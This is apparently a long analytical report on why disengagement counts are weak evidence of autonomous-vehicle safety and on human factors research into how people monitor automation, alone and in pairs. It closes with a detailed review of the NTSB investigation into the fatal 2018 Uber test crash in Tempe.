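For a 1,000 km demonstration with no events, the rule gives an upper bound of 3 events per 1,000 km, or one every 333 km. This bound applies only to the conditions of the demonstration, including its operator. With the model's cautious operator, who intervenes every 250 km on average, the car would complete 1,000 km without an intervention about 2 percent of the time. With the reluctant operator, it would do so 37 percent of the time. If the developer made five such runs with the reluctant operator and showed the public only the best, there would be a 90 percent chance that the run shown had no interventions.

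When there are events to count, the relative uncertainty depends on their number, not on the distance driven. At 95 percent confidence, a count of x has a margin of error of roughly 1.96 ÷ √x, as a fraction of the count. For the 30 disengagements that Seegert and colleagues recorded in 236 km, this is 36 percent either way. Their average of one every 7.9 km is thus consistent with a long-run average from about 5.5 to nearly 12 km. If a developer reports a one-third improvement between two samples of this size, the difference may be due to chance.

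Deaths are so rare that the distances become enormous. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. They started from the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the chance of completing a mile without a failure and C the level of confidence, the number of failure-free miles needed is

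n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

At 95 percent confidence, the required distance is 275 million miles, and the rule of three gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 percent, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries.

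Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles to the end of March 2026, and its next analysis covered more than 270 million to the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, its cars would cover the RAND distance in less than a year and a half. Waymo reports that its cars' rate of crashes with serious injuries or worse is 95 percent below the human benchmark. Injuries are common enough for such a distance to be informative. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show a lower rate. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see Waymo's data as limited because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and because catastrophic crashes are rare.

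A trial with safety operators can't supply this kind of evidence. At 25 miles an hour, one car covers 200 miles in an eight-hour shift, so 275 million miles would take almost 1.4 million shifts. Even then, the result would describe the ADS and its crew together. *TreeIRL* (2025), which compares driving software on public roads, leaves real collisions out of its road metrics because they "will always be 0" with a safety driver ready to take over. Safety drivers don't prevent every collision, but leaving the metric out is still right, because a clean crash record under supervision may reflect only good supervision.

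The RAND calculation also assumes that neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes. The software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the calculation's conclusion, points this out in a message that Jones quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list discussion. A car on trial may get new software every few weeks, and on a strict view each update resets the accumulated test distance to zero.

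Developers can reduce the test miles required by using other evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) proposes a Bayesian method, which starts from a degree of belief and updates it with the test results. The assessor states only what she can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the design already meets its safety goal, and the method then uses the most pessimistic starting belief compatible with that statement. In the paper's example, 69 million miles without a death are enough, compared with RAND's 275 million. This reduction is only as sound as the prior confidence, which has to come from simulation and from checks on the design. The method can also require more miles than the classical calculation. In an example with one death, it requires 3.9 billion miles instead of 243 million.

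### The best case for counting

Some statisticians still treat the disengagement rate as a measure of reliability. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses it as a proxy for the vehicle's reliability when planning acceptance tests, and *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) includes disengagement records among its data for evaluating AI systems. Disengagements have the practical advantage of being far more common than crashes, so a developer can learn something from them within weeks.

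An intervention count works as a proxy only if operators keep the same threshold for intervening. In an acceptance test that allows at most 5 interventions in 2,000 km, the vehicle in the model would pass 19 percent of the time with the cautious operator and 98 percent with the reluctant one. Better statistics cannot correct for this difference unless the tester knows something about the operators.

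Intervention counts are most defensible when a team compares versions of its own software in the same city and under the same rules. *TreeIRL* is a good example. Engineers tested four planners (the software that decides how the car moves) in Motional's self-driving system on public roads in Las Vegas, with a safety driver and a test engineer on board. The new planner averaged 17.89 miles per safety takeover and the weakest of the others averaged 1.43. Those averages come from about 15 takeovers in 268 miles and 45 in 64 miles. Allowing for chance alone, the new planner's true advantage over the weakest is probably between 7-fold and 22-fold. Even the low end exceeds the fourfold effect of the reluctant operator in the model.

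The same data are much weaker on finer distinctions. The second-best planner also had about 15 takeovers, but in 116 miles, and its takeover rate could be anywhere from 1.1 to nearly 5 times the new planner's. Cut-ins by other cars caused no takeovers with either planner. By the rule of three, the rate of such takeovers could still be as high as one every 89 miles for the new planner and one every 39 miles for the other, so the test can't rank them on cut-ins.

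The engineers replayed the takeovers in simulation and found that a substantial number were unnecessary. *TreeIRL* still defends the measure, arguing that takeovers reflect how safe the ride feels, which matters to passengers. That is a reasonable argument for using takeovers to compare comfort and trust. For comparing safety, it would help to keep the driver from knowing which version is running, since a driver who expects a poor planner will probably take over sooner.

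A developer can also use the count to follow one fleet over time. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. These models extrapolate how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix faults. After correcting the models for their past errors, the paper put the median distance to the next disengagement at 7,000 to 8,000 miles. A test manager can use such a forecast for planning, but it can't establish that the latest software is safe, because an update may make the car worse and the forecast will not change until the next failure.

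Sorting interventions before counting them makes the figure less sensitive to the operator. In the model, the vehicle travels about 1,540 km with the cautious operator, and 2,000 km with the reluctant one, for each intervention that a replay confirms was necessary. The reluctant operator's figure is therefore 30 percent higher, compared with 300 percent higher when every intervention is counted. This lower sensitivity depends on an accurate replay, and the count still omits failures that the operator let through.

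Fixed rules can't keep the operators' attention constant, though. Suppose automation complacency raises the cautious operator's miss rate from 10 to 30 percent over a year in which the ADS does not change. Her interventions fall from 36 to 28 per 10,000 km, the average distance between them grows from 278 to 357 km, and the developer's chart shows a steady improvement.

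## What experiments show about people who monitor automation, alone and in pairs

The operator whose miss rate tripled in a year is hypothetical, but experiments have measured the effect behind her decline, automation complacency. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth described a different effect, the vigilance decrement, in which long spells of dull watching cause people to lose attention. Even a well-rested operator can be complacent, so the breaks that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends should reduce the vigilance decrement but probably do little about complacency.

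### Rare failures and other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at their job. This happened when participants had other work to do besides monitoring. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This finding supports the consortium's rule that the primary operator's only responsibility is safety. A second operator can therefore help by taking other work off the primary operator, even without ever spotting a hazard.

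People with an automated aid can miss many more of the events it fails to announce than people without one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick, watching gauges and pressing a button at each waypoint. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events needing a response. The aid missed 6 out of 100 events, and the students knew that it was imperfect. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six events, while students without it missed 0.18.

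The participants relied on the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. The scepticism that the consortium looks for in recruits is evidently not enough by itself to prevent this reliance. Overall, the aid still improved performance, from about 84 correct responses per 100 events to about 89. A supervised ADS could likewise reduce the total number of errors while making it less likely that anyone catches those that remain.

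Failures in a test car can be much rarer than in these experiments. Skitka's students met six in just over an hour, while an operator supervising a mature ADS may wait days for one that matters. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, notes that people tend to miss rare targets in tasks such as baggage screening and mammography. Laboratory results therefore probably understate how badly an operator would do late in a development programme. Airports insert fake threats into X-ray images so that screeners find something now and then. The consortium rules out deliberate faults on public roads, so a developer can do the equivalent only on a closed track, where operators know to expect faults.

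*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

A complacent monitor may also look attentive. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot marked every defect for the first three quarters of the session, then missed five. Students working after the robot found 3.30 of those five on average, compared with 4.23 for those working alone. Yet both groups spent as long searching, uncovered as much of each picture and rated their own effort equally highly.

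The size of this gap is uncertain because each group had only about 20 people and there were only five defects to find. But the task is similar to an operator's in a test car, since a person checks the work of a machine that has long worked without error. A camera would have caught the Tempe operator looking away from the road, but it can't detect this kind of inattention. An operator's own assurance that she was paying attention isn't much better evidence.

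### Taking over in time

An operator who notices a problem still has to act in time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how drivers resume control. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An earlier analysis of 520 takeovers from the literature found an average of 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers.

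At 40 km/h, a car covers about 13 metres in 1.14 seconds and 30 metres in 2.72. In the invented drive, the man was 25 metres away and the car needed about 8 metres to stop once the driver braked. The driver who was quicker to brake would stop about 4 metres short of the man, and the slower one would hit him before braking.

Liang and colleagues treat the difference between the two averages as a warning about applying simulator results to real roads. The manufacturers' drivers were also presumably supervising their cars, whereas many simulator participants were reading, phoning or watching videos. The lower average is therefore the better guide to a safety operator with her hands near the wheel, but times vary widely. The four manufacturers' own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and a minority of drivers generally take far longer than the mean. Even undistracted people take longer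 in complicated traffic. In one simulator study that the review covers, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic.

All of these times also start with a request. If the software hasn't detected a pedestrian, it won't issue a request, and the operator has to notice the problem before she can begin to respond.

A quick takeover isn't necessarily safe. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied recordings of ordinary drivers using assistance systems that they had to supervise. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to collision (how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed) fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.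 When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

A gap keeps closing while the brakes take effect, so the drivers did not necessarily make matters worse. For the same reason, an operator who waits for what feels like the last safe moment will usually act too late.

In the same recordings, drivers who braked or steered began to do so before the system disengaged in 65.6 percent of cases. A log that times the intervention from the disengagement can therefore make an operator look slower than she was. A counterfactual replay that starts at the disengagement would attribute some of her braking to the ADS.

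### Whether a second person helps

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared pairs with people working alone. According to Skitka's NASA report, 48 pairs and 48 individuals, all students, did the same flight tasks with the same kind of imperfect aid. Both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring. One flew and pressed the buttons, while the other also worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and pairs did no better than individuals.

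This is discouraging for trials that ask the second operator to both watch for hazards and keep the log. Students trained on the typical errors people make with automation followed fewer wrong instructions from the aid than students given ordinary training (2.59 out of six compared with 3.84), but they missed just as many unannounced events. Missed events matter more than wrong instructions for safety operators, because the usual danger is a hazard that nobody points out.

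The pairs may have suffered from social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one's own. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured effort directly in 36 participants who ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check an automated process by opening its raw data. People working alone made full checks in 112 of 144 cases on average, while people who believed that a partner was checking the same process did so in 85. Two partners' checks together covered 125 cases, which was not significantly more than the 112 checked by one person working alone.

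The experiment had too few participants to rule out a modest benefit from the second person. But pairs were clearly ahead for only the first eight minutes, much less than the length of a shift in a test car, and then the people working alone almost caught up.

In two further experiments, Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested individual feedback as a remedy. When participants expected the experimenters to evaluate only the team, they found 25 percent fewer automation failures than people working alone, and pairs lost their advantage over individuals. A loss of that size would raise a miss rate of 10 percent to 32.5 percent, which is above the rate at which a second operator stops helping in the model. When participants expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

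This is probably the most useful result for anyone designing a two-person trial, because individual feedback is easy to give. A developer could review a sample of recordings and tell each operator which hazards she reacted to and which she missed. The feedback should not include how many times she took over.

Results from airline pilots are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to how they performed in simulated flights. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. However, the researchers made that comparison after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

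Two people do much better when they work one after the other. In the first of Cymek's 2024 experiments, 60 participants searched blurred images for a rare letter, much as radiologists search mammograms for tumours. People working alone found 3.58 of every nine targets. Two inspectors who couldn't see each other's marks found 6.38 between them, slightly more than expected from two people working alone, and neither inspector loafed. In a second experiment, the second inspectors could see their partner's marks. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors, but the pairs still found nearly twice as many targets as individuals.

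An inspector can take her time over an image but a driver can't, so these results support having a second person review the recordings more than having a second person watch in the car. A reviewer who doesn't know where the crew took over could search for places where they should have done so, such as the red light in the invented drive. Cymek's independent pairs also raised more false alarms than individuals, 3.00 per 320 images compared with 1.60. A false alarm wastes a few minutes in a review, but it may cause a needless hard stop in a moving car.

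A crew on the road resembles the pairs that loafed in that both people monitor at the same time and the second often has other work. But the partners in the chemical plant experiment sat behind partitions and were not allowed to talk, whereas a good crew talks and divides the work. Social loafing tends to be worse when two people's contributions duplicate each other, so in theory, having one person watch the road and the other the screen should reduce it. However, Skitka's pairs, whose roles were partly separate, did no better than people working alone.

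The evidence on spoken communication is weaker. *Human Error and Group Work*, a set of lecture slides by Johnson, cites research in which captains of the more effective flight crews voiced more plans and asked for more information. This is only a correlation, and good captains may talk more because they have attention to spare. In a test car, the primary operator could similarly say what she expects the ADS to do next, so that the second operator can notice sooner when it does something else.

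### Taking over when nothing has failed

Operators also take over when the ADS would have handled the situation without them. *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?* (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024) reports a driving-simulator experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute with 23 of the institute's researchers. The automated car had to pass a stopped vehicle by moving into the oncoming lane. It could handle every scenario, but the participants did not know that, and they took over in 57 of 276 overtaking manoeuvres. All 57 would be false positives under the classification that Seegert and colleagues used in Munich.

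Participants took over most often when oncoming cars were distant, in 37 percent of overtakings, compared with 16 percent when oncoming cars were near and 9 percent when there were none. When oncoming cars were near, the automated car clearly had to wait. When they were distant, participants doubted whether the system had detected them, and some found the system too slow or too cautious. Participants also complained that the display did not always show oncoming vehicles. Better information might therefore have prevented some of the takeovers. Seegert and colleagues suggest the same about their own test driver.

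In another 108 overtakings, participants wanted to take over but held back. If they had acted every time, the number of takeovers would have nearly tripled, from 57 to 165, with the same software and simulated road. Participants had at least three years of research experience in automotive engineering, human factors or related fields, so expertise evidently doesn't eliminate precautionary interventions.

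On real roads, drivers make many corrections for reasons unrelated to safety. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) followed 17 Porsche employees as each commuted for a week. Their cars controlled speed but not steering, and the drivers recorded a spoken reason after each intervention. They intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 km, or once every 1.3 km. With every driver weighted equally, 53.7 percent of the interventions reflected personal preference, most often a wish to change speed on a straight road. Another 12.3 percent corrected wrong information, such as a misread speed limit or an undetected car ahead.

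Preferences also varied among drivers. Six of the 17 accounted for more than 80 percent of the interventions that delayed slowing down for a lower speed limit. A safety operator should not take over because she wants to drive faster, but she might do so because a junction feels uncomfortable. Vehicle data alone often can't distinguish such an intervention from a response to a fault. Asking for a spoken reason straight away, as the Porsche study did, captures what the operator thought before she learns the result of a replay.

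Other people also affect the decision to take over. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users, recruited mainly through online communities. Many disengaged the automation because they expected it to fail, and some because its behaviour embarrassed them, made a passenger uncomfortable or risked angering other drivers. With a councillor in the back seat, an operator might therefore let the car carry on to avoid spoiling the demonstration, or take over early to stop it doing something awkward.

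None of these studies of voluntary takeover paid or scored people for intervening less, so they don't show how far a penalty raises an operator's threshold for taking over. An experimenter could test this in a simulator like the Japanese one by telling half the participants that each takeover would count against them. The closest evidence comes from *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, where participants monitored more carefully because they expected individual feedback. How people expect to be judged can therefore change their behaviour within a single experiment. But that feedback encouraged them to look harder for failures, whereas a penalty for takeovers would discourage them from acting on what they had already seen.

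## The investigation of the fatal Uber test crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle had one safety operator on board, although Uber's rules had required two until the previous autumn. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). That report and the factual reports behind it make Uber's change the best-documented case of a developer changing the number of safety operators in each vehicle.

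### From two operators to one

The operator joined Uber's Advanced Technologies Group in June 2017 and trained to work in a crew of two. The person in the driver's seat watched the road and prepared to take over. The "event tagger" in the front passenger seat used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* also lists calling out road signs, helping to navigate and talking to the base among the tagger's duties. The job was therefore more like that of the StreetWise engineer in London than that of a lookout.

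In September and October 2017, Uber went from two operators in each test car to one, who both monitored the driving and tagged events. Uber told investigators that one person could now do the tagging because a new tablet in the car reduced it to one or two taps. It also said that the change let it increase the number of test vehicles, which fits the pressure for mileage that some insiders have described. The extra cars probably benefited Uber more than the simpler tagging did.

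When an operator took over, the tablet also displayed two icons for ten seconds, "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation and "Autonomy" for a non-hazardous one, usually odd behaviour by the ADS. Uber told operators to press one if possible. Like the spoken reasons in the Porsche study, the label recorded the operator's view at the time, but the operator had to choose it while driving manually. There was no icon for takeovers made when the operator was unsure of the hazard, so a precautionary intervention could end up under either label.

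The NTSB accepted that the tablet made the work simpler, but concluded that removing the second operator took away a safeguard and increased the demands on the remaining operator, who now had to look away from the road to tag events. The finding about increased demands fits the experiments in which people missed more failures when they had other work to do. However, tagging played no part in this crash, because the operator had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes.

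### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. Its radar detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres ahead, and the system tracked her until the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
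| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the ADS plans to steer around it |
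| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the ADS suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds and the ADS plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Bicycle | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber knew that people crossed in such places, because it used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for them.

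The ADS detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The ADS then held back its planned braking for one second, to allow time for it to check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or for the operator to take over.

Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently when nothing was there. This was a reasonable concern, because a test car that brakes unexpectedly may have another vehicle close behind it. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The report doesn't link these rear-end crashes to false alarms.

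If the hazard was still there after one second, the ADS braked only if braking within its limits would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, but did not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. This design left the most dangerous cases to the operator. She received no alert when suppression began, so she had to notice that the car was not braking. An attentive operator might also have lost time by waiting for the ADS to act while it delayed its response to let her take over.

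Uber expected operators to intervene in these emergencies if a collision was imminent, but not if the software had made an error. A safety-priority rule would tell operators to take over without trying to work out which was the case. Uber's general instructions were closer to such a rule, since they told operators to take control after any unsafe manoeuvre.

The suppression probably made only a small difference to this impact; the limits on braking and the earlier classification errors mattered more. Under the 5 m/s³ limit, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds were left. If the ADS had started braking immediately within its limits, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39.

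The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever the ADS was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the car had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system active. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also found on a closed course that a standard car of this model either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

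Uber had thus removed an automatic safeguard to solve a technical problem, and had removed the second operator so that it could run more cars. As a result, it relied more heavily on the remaining operator.

### What the operator was doing

A camera in the car recorded the operator's face. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34 percent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The longest glance of the trip, 26.5 seconds, came on the previous lap, on the same section of North Mill Avenue.

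The safety operator's phone was in the console, and her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradict this. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it.

The operator had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. In a statement attached to the report, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, attributed her behaviour to those uneventful runs. An alert earlier in the trip may also have given her false confidence that she could use a phone and still respond in time. About 19 minutes before the crash, the automated driving system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, but on North Mill Avenue the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

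The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. It measured the lower figure from when the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact and 74 metres from the crash site, because drivers in a curve often don't look beyond their own lane. It measured the higher figure from when the radar detected her. In both cases, the NTSB appears to have subtracted the roughly two seconds that the car needed to stop.

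This estimate is slightly cautious, because a braking car covers less ground each second than one at a steady speed. The Volvo needed about 22 metres to stop. An operator who noticed Herzberg at the end of the curve could have driven another 52 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, before having to brake. Liang and colleagues report that drivers in real cars took an average of 1.14 seconds to respond to a takeover request. An operator who receives no request needs longer, but many would probably have stopped in time.

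The human factors specialist Marc Green disagrees in *Death By Uber 4*, arguing that few supervisors of a reliable automated car would have avoided Herzberg even if they had been looking ahead, because she wore dark clothes, pushed a dark bicycle and crossed where nobody expected a pedestrian. The disagreement depends largely on when a person could have seen her. Herzberg becomes visible on the car's video only about two seconds before impact. If the operator could see no better than the camera, the operator had about 0.7 seconds to start braking in time to avoid the collision, and would probably have been too late.

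The camera recording was a poor guide to what the operator could see. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same hour a few nights later and found visibility considerably better than in the recording. A police officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague dressed similarly to Herzberg from 194 metres away. The test supports the NTSB's conclusion, although the officer knew where to look and had plenty of time. The NTSB concluded only that an attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or reduced its force, and even an operator who braked too late to stop would have hit Herzberg more slowly.

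### Cameras that supervisors rarely checked

Uber could have discovered the phone use, since the camera that recorded the operator was there to monitor operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber said that managers made spot-checks, usually after a report of a possible violation, but it couldn't document how often.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. This is a minimum, since managers looked at so few recordings. Uber dismissed nine of the operators and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary rules made dismissal the penalty for using a phone while operating a vehicle. Uber therefore knew before the crash that it had a recurring problem with operators using phones.

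Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed recordings of this operator. Her supervisors had never reprimanded her, and she received a bonus for the last quarter of 2017, when she began working alone. The bonus criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which Uber could assess without knowing whether she watched the road.

Moving to one operator also weakened the existing oversight. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, and these reports could prompt a check of the video. Once operators worked alone, colleagues were much less likely to see a phone in the console. Regular reviews of recordings could have made up for some of this loss, but Uber did not introduce them.

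Uber had a technical team for system safety, but no formal safety plan and no dedicated manager to assess the risks of road testing. The head of operations, who ran the test programme, was also responsible for assessing its risks, despite having no experience in safety management. The NTSB saw the same weak commitment to safety in Uber's drug tests, which the company required but carried out only sporadically. Robbie Miller, an Uber manager, warned colleagues about the test programme a few days before the crash.

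The investigation did not find that the operator saw a hazard and chose not to intervene, or that intervention counts affected her bonus. She failed to intervene because she was not watching the road. The crash therefore provides little evidence about whether operators avoid intervening to keep reported counts low. It is much better evidence about supervision and crew size.

### What Uber changed

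Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again had two operators, now called mission specialists. The one in the driver's seat only watched the road and took over when necessary. The one in the passenger seat handled the tagging and, under the new rules, was also explicitly responsible for monitoring the road and the ADS.

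A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. Nobody could spend more than four hours per shift in the driver's seat, or more than two without a break. Before the crash, operators could drive for up to ten hours, with a mandatory break only after four and a half.

Uber also ended braking suppression, raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³, and kept Volvo's emergency braking active. It reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, though its cars were now driving at 25 mph or less, where false alarms may be less of a problem than at 45 mph. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the system recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber ran this simulation itself, after its engineers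 had studied the crash for months, so the result shows little more than that they had fixed this fault.

Uber moved operator training and operational safety into a new safety department, separate from the teams that developed and tested the ADS. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop because of a safety concern. According to Streetsblog USA's *Report Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), the company acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job would be. In 2020, Uber promised to publish more about the safety of its cars (Laing, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, 2020).

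Pennsylvania published its first guidance on testing automated vehicles in July 2018, after the crash. A developer that wanted a permit to test above 25 mph had to put a second operator in the front seat or give a single operator enhanced training. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. By late 2019, every developer testing in the state used two operators. Because the permit was voluntary, this suggests that developers saw some value in a second operator, or at least did not want to be the only one testing without one after Tempe.

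### Would a second operator have prevented the crash?

The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator reduced the redundancy of Uber's safeguards, leaving fewer independent chances to catch a failure. This conclusion about risk is sound, but it doesn't establish that a second operator would have saved Herzberg.

A second person might have helped by seeing the pedestrian and calling out. If the tagger had noticed her at the end of the curve and needed half a second to recognise the danger and another half to speak, about 1.6 of the 2.6 seconds would have been left for the operator to look up from her phone, understand the warning and brake. This was possible, but only if the tagger had been watching the road instead of the laptop. The experiments with pairs give little reason to assume this. In Skitka's simulated flights, pairs missed as many unannounced events as people working alone.

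A second operator could also have discouraged the first from watching television. The NTSB hints at this when it describes the second operator as a reminder of the first one's responsibilities. Deterrence seems the more likely benefit in this case, because a second operator would have needed luck to spot Herzberg in time but would have had 39 minutes on public roads to notice that the first kept looking at a phone. The laboratory studies don't test this effect, because their participants had no phones that a partner could have discouraged them from using.

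Uber's records could help to test whether a second crew member deterred phone use. The 18 phone violations came from a period that included both one-person and two-person crews, and the NTSB doesn't break them down by crew size. If most of them happened with a tagger in the car, the second person was a weak deterrent. A comparison would also have to account for how many recordings managers checked, since a lone operator had no colleague on board to report her.

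The crash history is also inconclusive. Uber's records cover about 18 months, and in roughly the last five its cars had one operator. If crew size made no difference and Uber drove the same distance every month, there would be about a 28 percent chance of a single fatal crash falling in those five months. The chance would be higher if Uber drove more in that period, as it intended. The other 37 crashes and incidents don't show whether crew size mattered, because the NTSB doesn't sort them by crew size and most happened when other vehicles ran into the test cars.

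Uber's later record could not have settled the question either, because the company brought back the second operator at the same time as it lowered the vehicles' speed, changed the software, re-enabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking and began live monitoring. Any improvement could have come from any of these changes.

### The operator as probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

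Green argues that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, which explained that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation and that Uber had put the operator in that position without effective safeguards. He thinks the NTSB singled her out because she was the last person who could have changed the outcome, although Uber had far more time, knowledge and resources to prevent the crash.

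Green is right that Uber should have foreseen the lapse. It had already caught 18 operators using phones, and a developer can't make a trial safe by assuming that every operator will follow the rules. He is less convincing when he treats the operator's behaviour as inevitable. Nobody can concentrate perfectly for 73 laps, but the operator began streaming a television show before the car reached a public road. She knew that Uber prohibited phone use, and she chose to start the show, whereas people don't choose to let their minds wander. The complacent participants in *Lean back or lean in?*, by contrast, searched for as long as everyone else and still missed defects.

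The NTSB criticised Uber more harshly than its statement of probable cause suggests. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt describing the actions of both the ADS and the operator as "symptoms of a deeper problem". In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), he calls the crash the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that did not put safety first. Landsberg also accused Uber of automation complacency for dropping the observer when everything seemed to be going well. NACTO, an association of city transport officials, praised the investigation's focus on systemic causes in *NTSB Finds Inadequate Safeguards in Place for Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Across U.S.*

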